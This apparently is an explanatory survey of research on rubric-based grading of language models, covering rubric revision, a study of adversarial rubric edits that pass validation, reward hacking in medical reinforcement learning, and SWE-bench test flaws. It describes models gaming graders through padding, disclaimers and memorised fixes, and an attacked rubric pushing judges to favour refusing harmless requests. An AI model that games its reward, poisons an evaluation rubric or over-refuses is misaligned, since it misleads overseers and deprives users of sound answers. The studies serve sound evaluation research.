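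Then Opus reviewed the improved rubric without labels. It removed the new question in nearly every system, and the share of unplanned misses caught fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. In the payroll system, it called the question "vague" and objected that the question's example hinted at nonexistent weaknesses in keys and passwords. But the unplanned weakness there was a set of old access keys, which Opus had no way to detect.

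The models chose poorly what to delete, judging by the credit and blame figures. Over all the revisions, they removed 186 questions. Of these, 78 had each caught a flawed report that every other question missed, and only two had any blame.

Letting the model write its own test reports didn't help either. The judge's verdicts matched what the model intended on at least 71 of 72 test reports, but the share of real correct reports that passed stayed at 5.6%. The model had put advice into its examples of good reports, so the tests contained the same mistake as the rubric.

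The results on RAGTruth were similar. On responses set aside for evaluation, one revision based on human labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round of review without labels lowered it to 46.4%. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) also used human judgments to revise questions. They looked at where models and experts disagreed on a 21-question checklist for scientific papers, then reworded the unclear questions with advice from eight experts. Agreement between the two then improved.

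Asgari and colleagues suggest preventing drift by accepting or rejecting each edit separately. Their best method blocks new questions that cause false fails and protects any question that was written by people, came from labels, or is the only one to catch some flaw. It kept nine of ten revised rubrics within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded a protected question so heavily that the program treated it as new.

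### Edits that pass validation

Testing a revised rubric on labeled examples helps only if the examples resemble the cases where people will use it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for rubric edits that make a judge worse on one set of examples, the target, without making it worse on another, the benchmark. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the rubric to fix the judge's apparent errors. The benchmark errors were real, but the target errors were correct judgments that the researchers presented as mistakes, so the model made the rubric worse while trying to improve it. The researchers kept only versions that did at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark examples.

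The largest effect was on choosing the less harmful of two answers. The researchers optimized the rubric for Qwen3 14B and then gave it to two other judges. These are the shares of choices that matched human preferences, before and after the edits:

| Judge | Benchmark | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.7% → 68.2% | 82.2% → 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% → 68.9% | 73.1% → 54.3% |

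On the benchmark, the new rubric looks like an improvement with every judge. Two AI evaluators and human reviewers, comparing the rubrics blind, also tended to prefer the edited versions, so reading the new rubric wouldn't have raised suspicion. In one example, the edits treated not engaging with a request as the safest choice, so the judge favored refusing even harmless requests. The largest drop for judgments of helpfulness was 9.5 points.

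These figures come from a deliberate attack, so they overstate what careless editing would do. When Ding and colleagues optimized the rubric for the benchmark alone, Qwen3's accuracy on the four targets changed by −4.7 to +2.4 points. The judges also chose between two answers without a formula for the verdict, so an edit could change how much weight they gave each consideration. A fixed scoring rule would prevent that, but Opus's revisions of the security rubrics show that it doesn't protect against bad questions.

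The usual safeguards helped only a little. A majority vote among three judges reduced the 27.9-point drop with Qwen3 to 25.7 points. Requiring the rubric to do well on a second benchmark too didn't reduce it.

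## Training a model on its rubric score: two medical experiments

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. OpenAI's rule-based rewards used a single list of statements to train refusals, and later methods use a separate rubric for every prompt. Errors in a score do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that benefit from a judge's mistake or a gap in the rubric. The score can keep rising while the answers move away from what the developers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking.

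### From a rubric score to a reward

Reinforcement learning works well for math and code because a program can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to open-ended medical and scientific questions by replacing the program with a rubric. For each question, a model used a reference answer to write a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. In the version with a computed score, these labels are worth 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 points. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the mistake.

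One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose). Correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. Suppose one answer calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it, with no warning, while another is just "about 150 mEq over four hours".

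| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Full dose | "About 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Applies the formula for the total need | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the patient gets only part of it at first | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the calculation and then the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | no |
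| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids giving the full amount without naming the risks | 0.9 | no | yes |

The answer with the overdose scores 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38, and the answer with the safe dose scores 1.9 out of 5.3, or 0.36. A complete answer would score higher than both, but if a model produced only these two, training would favor the overdose.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several answers to the same prompt. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o mini judged them. A program then turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

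$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge mistakenly gives the last answer 0.8, its advantage rises to +0.30 and those of the two middle answers fall to −0.90, so training makes the worst answer more likely and two better ones less likely.

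Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of producing the reward. These are the resulting scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of training:

| What the judge had when it rated an answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
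| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

In all five cases the judge gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, so these results show that a rubric helps a judge that rates the response as a whole. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on the computed weighted sum. These models also did better than the untrained model, but those trained on the overall rating did best. They concluded that fixed sums are easier to interpret but "can be brittle".

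GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards in these experiments and also graded the trained models in the main comparison, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have seemed better than it was. The rubric's relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7% on a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Even so, Fan and colleagues still described the weighted sum as the default in November 2026.

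### When the judge credits what isn't there

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, studied what a model learns from such a sum. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the small model in the earlier experiments, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The judge was either GPT-4o mini (weak) or gpt-oss-120b (strong). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to the same answers, but its scores were not used in training.

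Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. Let $N_i$ be 1 if criterion $i$ is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and let $J_i$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The share of false credits, weighted by importance, is

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

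Some of the rise could be less worrying, because once a model stops improving, the judge's random mistakes make up more of what is new even if they don't become more frequent. But the rewards from GPT-4o mini also kept rising while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

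Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. These made-up answers would fail it in each of the three ways:

| Kind of error | Share | An answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Gives the increase in plasma but not the dilution |
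| The judge infers something unstated | 34.6% | Calls mild anemia normal in pregnancy, without the reason |
| The answer is only on a related point | 29.4% | Mentions that pregnancy affects the blood |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. The stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Models sorted the errors by type, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

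An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large effect. On about 3,200 medical criteria with expert labels, GPT-4o mini had a macro F1 of 76.3, compared with 80.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members. A four-point gap may hardly matter when a judge grades answers that nobody has optimized for it, but in training the model produces more and more of the answers that the judge misgrades.

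In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) studied an extreme case they call "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives credit even though the required content is missing altogether. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines vary by region, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

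To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers with a credited criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general statements. As judges, GPT-4o mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini still credited 69.8%. Both still credited more than 90% when GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, so the judges reacted to the missing content, but far too little. Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score separately whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, and to count only the lowest score.

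With a weak judge, the training score also can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. While training is improving the answers, this likelihood approaches the likelihood with the rubric. Under the weak judge, the gap between the two likelihoods stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

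The same test suggests that the model could already produce much of what the rubrics required before training. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical criteria, while the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without them.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A perfect judge would not solve everything, because the rubric itself can be incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained by the strong judge on 500 medical prompts. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

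| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100. They contained more claims and more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and less than 9% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it might be wrong, padded or irrelevant. During training, the weighted share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while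 the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, perhaps the easiest thing to add, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This explanation fits the data, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training a model on more balanced rubrics. Also, the judges without rubrics were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that standard, but the prompt penalized the kind of answer that the training had produced, so another prompt might have given a less lopsided result.

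### When easy criteria make up for important ones

Four months later, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blamed the scoring rule. The study trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection of model-written rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues had used. It then measured the model's "coverage" and "appropriateness" on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which concern whether the reply makes the right decision for the user.

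Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The usual score alone would have shown an improvement. The trained model answered the test message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which concerns buried emergency referrals.

The study's explanation is compensation, the weakness of weighted sums that already appeared in HealthBench's scoring. In training it becomes an incentive. Suppose the rubric for the fever question has six criteria:

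| Group | Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Asks the baby's age | 3 | yes | yes |
| Urgency | Sends a baby under three months to a doctor at once | 5 | yes | no |
| Urgency | Names warning signs such as trouble breathing | 2 | yes | yes |
| Home care | Recommends fluids | 2 | no | yes |
| Home care | Recommends light clothing | 2 | no | yes |
| Home care | Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | no | yes |

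The short reply earns 10 of 16 points, or 0.63. The long reply earns 11, or 0.69, although it leaves out the one piece of advice that could save the baby's life. Advice about fluids earns 2 of the 16 points however bad the rest of the reply is, and it is much easier to produce than a correct medical decision.

The proposed alternative divides the criteria into groups that must hold together. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the reply complies with criterion $i$ (by doing what it should or avoiding what it shouldn't) and 0 if not, and let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$. The result for the group, its weight, and the total reward are

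$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

This method applies the all-must-pass rule within each group, then takes a weighted sum across the groups. The short reply still scores 10/16 because it meets every criterion in the urgency group. The long reply gets nothing for that group and scores 6/16, or 0.38.

Grouping also changes which improvements pay. If a model meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, the value of learning to meet criterion $i$ reliably depends on the rest of its group:

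$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

If the model meets the other two urgency criteria 90% of the time, the advice to see a doctor is worth 10/16 × 0.81, or 0.51, compared with 0.31 under the plain sum. If it meets the other two home-care criteria half the time, recommending fluids is worth 0.09 instead of 0.13.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks, uses a different method to limit how much other criteria can make up for a failed one. Its writers can mark a criterion as a "blocker", and an output that fails it can't score above a cap, for example 0.60. If sending the youngest babies to a doctor were a blocker with that cap, the long reply would drop from 0.69 to 0.60, just below the short one. The benchmark also has conditions called "gates", and an output that violates one scores zero.

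### Testing the scoring rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents a full method, ProRubric, that goes further than the formula. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a failure clause, which is a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The study also trained models with simpler changes, to find out which ones matter:

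| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
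| ProRubric, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Answers that were 42% shorter did hardly any better, so length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that loss. Having the judge read the whole list and give one rating recovered nearly 40%, as much as ProRubric did. Even with ProRubric, the model's answers were far less appropriate than before training.

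The overall rating also worked well, so it is doubtful that the all-must-pass rule explains the improvement. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as ProRubric's strict version (36.3), and so did treating the whole rubric as a single group (36.9). The study acknowledges this and concludes only that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results works less well. In practice, the judge gives each group of criteria one yes/no verdict instead of calculating the product in the formula, so each verdict is a small holistic judgment. All the repairs therefore lose some of the transparency that was the reason for using narrow questions.

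A high score in one group can also still make up for a low score in another. In one of the study's examples, someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines 32 criteria into four groups and adds up the weights in each. The group about possible causes gets 118 of the 233 points, and the group about getting urgent care gets only 59. A reply could fail to send this person to a hospital and still score 0.75, because the original rubric had so many criteria about causes.

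### Weighing the two explanations

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics leave too much out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the problem is adding up the criterion scores. The best evidence for the second view is the grouping experiment, which kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they were combined. The change helped, which it shouldn't have if missing criteria were the whole problem.

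But the study's results also support the first view. One experiment kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and coverage didn't suffer. The study doesn't count this as part of its method because the new criterion is very close to what the consensus criteria measure. That is a fair reason not to claim the gain, but the result is what one would expect if the rubrics had left out something important.

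Before training, the researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100. With the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Grouping the criteria eliminated that increase, so the gain came from the summing. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the weighted sum, because no criterion forbade it. With grouping, the test lowered the reward by only 1.4 points, but with ProRubric, whose failure clauses add new prohibitions, it lowered the reward by 5.8.

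The effect of deleting the most important advice is harder to explain with the compensation argument. The deletion lowered the score by 0.9 points with the weighted sum, 0.8 with groups and 2.2 with ProRubric, although a rule that prevents compensation should penalize this omission heavily. This may be because the original model's answers already failed most of the groups, so their scores had little room to fall.

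The two faults probably work together. Padding an answer raises a model's score because the sum rewards each addition and no criterion penalizes the clutter. Fixing either fault recovered about 30% of the loss, and ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered about 60%. Adjusting the weights is not enough. When the researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, appropriateness stayed at 25.3.

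The results differ by subject. In science, where the criteria often require deriving something rather than just mentioning it, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a separate four-part measure. Grouping the original criteria, rating the whole list, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 of these points. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5, so neither grouping nor rewriting seems to be enough alone in science.

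The study also trained the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score. In medicine, this simpler training did better than all of these rewards. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the original model, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Picking the best of six answers gives a model far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than hundreds of rounds of reinforcement learning. But the model lost 5.7 points on a test of medical exam questions, compared with almost no loss under ProRubric.

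### Judges without a rubric disagree

If reward hacking makes answers worse, judges who don't see the rubric should notice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after training with the weighted sum, in both orders. These are the shares of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the original model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
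| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges preferred the original model's answers, which agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' finding. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's, so training on weighted sums doesn't always make answers worse. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original, apparently because only DeepSeek-V4-Pro thought the trained model's answers were complete enough to excuse their length. The judges also disagreed about ProRubric's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model's in 33% of decided comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

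The size of the medical loss depended on the judge, even when the judges used the same consensus criteria. The scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fell by 28 points, but the scores given by Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge, fell by only 8. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

No clinicians rated the trained models' answers in either study. On HealthBench's existing physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 that physicians reached among themselves. It did worse on the criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57, and the training produced long, complicated answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, but on answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained on these rubrics. Doctors might find a long answer more useful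 than the judges do, or notice dangerous errors that the judges miss.

### Dropping criteria and attacking the rubric

An easier fix is to make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, earns a reward only some of the time.

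Without dropout, the two judges' scores again diverged. The training judge's score for Qwen3 8B's answers on HealthBench Hard kept rising, to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training, peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Dropout, which left out half of the criteria, raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a set of research questions.

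Dropout mostly slows the decline, since the highest medical score was about the same with it (31.5%) as without. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have done at least as well, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much here, or a signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found. Shifting weight toward the criteria that best separated the answers scored 27.0%, worse than making no change. Dropout also can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, because the model loses no points for it whichever criteria remain.

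*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults before training starts. One model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the first rubric gives it full marks because it covers only the capital's name. After several rounds of this process, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Models also decide which flaws are serious, so the method can fix only the rubric gaps that they recognize.

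## Passing the tests and failing expert review: code and research work

In the cases so far, a model answered the narrow questions, and it could misread the text or favor its own writing. For code, a program can answer them instead. A software test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and another program combines the test results into a verdict. If the score still misses something important, a biased judge can't be the reason, so the problem is probably in the questions or the scoring rule.

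### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem began as an issue, which is a public report of a bug or a missing feature, and a developer later fixed it. The model under test gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring, which uses two sets of tests that the model doesn't see:

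- Fix tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is correctly fixed.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the human fix, and show whether a change has broken anything else.

The all-must-pass rule applies to both sets together, and the benchmark score is the share of problems solved.

One of the problems comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` should find every number $x$ for which $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. With $a = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, one answer is 0, because 17 divides both 0 and 289. The function left this answer out. A fix test can call the function with these numbers and check that 0 is in the result.

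Testing code is about as transparent and consistent as an evaluation can be. A failed test shows which input caused the failure, and the same code change gets the same result on nearly every run.

### Passing code that nobody could merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with a manual review of the same code. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to solve 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

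One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and counts every emoji as one character. The developer who wrote the original function had also written 26 test cases for it. One calls the function with "hello" and the positions 0 and 3, which should return "hel". Another checks that the function doesn't split a family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined characters. None of the tests checks whether the function comes with instructions for using it.

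The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then read one attempt for each of 15 tasks and judged whether the project could merge it, which means adopting it into the shared code, without substantial further work. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed every test. These are the shares of attempts with each kind of problem:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
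|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, although four attempts is a very small sample. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing attempt, a third of the time the original developers took for the whole job. The estimate is rough because those developers didn't make it.

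The manual review was close to a checklist, although the study's title contrasts "algorithmic" with "holistic" evaluation. Each of the five problems got a 0 or a 1, and a change counted as mergeable only if it had none of them, which is the all-must-pass rule again. The two verdicts differ mainly because the tests don't measure four of the five problems. The reviewers' standard was also high. Both projects are large and mature, and METR notes that many software projects require less documentation and testing.

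### Asking the people who decide

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, this time with maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the newest. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They gave each one a holistic verdict, accepting it or asking for revisions as in their normal work, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

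On average, the models' approval rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, even after a correction for strict reviewing. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the issue, even though every test had passed. The mix of these problems differed between models, which the test score can't show. Claude Opus 4 got barely more changes approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

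Whether tests or maintainers judge the work also affects how capable a model seems. METR estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success drops to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. Both estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length.

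### Correcting for strict reviewers

Maintainers reject good work too. To find out how often, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The correction therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68:

$$\text{adjusted approval} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an accepted change}}{0.68}$$

The test score needs no correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

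Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues, and the maintainers accept 24 of those 60 changes. Its approval rate is 24%, which is 36 points below its test score. The adjusted rate is 24/0.68, or 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The real averages are close to this, with a gap of 35 points before the correction and 24 after it. They imply that the maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing changes, or about 40% after the correction, and "roughly half" lies between the two.

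The correction assumes that reviewers are equally strict with good changes from people and from models. This may not be quite true, since a maintainer could recognize a human change that the project had merged years ago. If so, the 68% is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The 68% could also easily be off by ten points because it is based on only 47 changes, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

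Fussiness about details doesn't seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable. When METR counted every change that reached 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. Approval seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this evidence is weak, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way. All the agents in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be quite different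 for current models.

### Correct solutions that fail the tests

Tests can also reject good work. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500, partly to remove such tests, but some remained. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

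In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the human solution that the issue never mentions. For example, a user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the types that programmers note in their code. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. If a model solves the problem with a function of any other name, the tests crash before checking anything.

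In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue doesn't describe. In the SymPy problem, for example, the human fix dealt with three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only the one about the missing 0. Models often corrected that and then failed the tests for the other two. The model-written questions for cloud security reports caused false fails in the same way, by requiring advice that the task hadn't asked for.

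The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, but it still amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without luck or inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Inside knowledge was common. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's development. The projects and their fixes are public, so models can learn them in training, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some fixes from memory. Passing a test that depends on a name missing from the issue is therefore mostly evidence that the model has seen the answer.

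In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that fails the tests. It checked this on 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found valid work for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because they measured different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a valid solution, while METR looked for valid solutions that had actually failed. A model that fails a flawed problem may have written bad code anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random.

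If more valid changes fail the tests than METR assumed, the gap between test score and approval shrinks. If the maintainers in the example above would also have accepted 4 of the 40 failing changes, the adjusted approval rate rises to 28/0.68, or 41%, and the gap falls from 25 points to 19. The gap falls even though the test results and the maintainers' decisions differ on more changes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total, as they do with FActScore.

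### Research work, graded by hand

Some of the best evidence on current models comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tested whether AI could do its staff's work. In October, the institute gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own Google account, and one attempt without help.

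The graders in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also used a rubric, whose items are the ones Epoch would use to evaluate an employee. A score is the share of items met, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. The results can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the record score on the index and that GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly tied with it.

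| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Rubric items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

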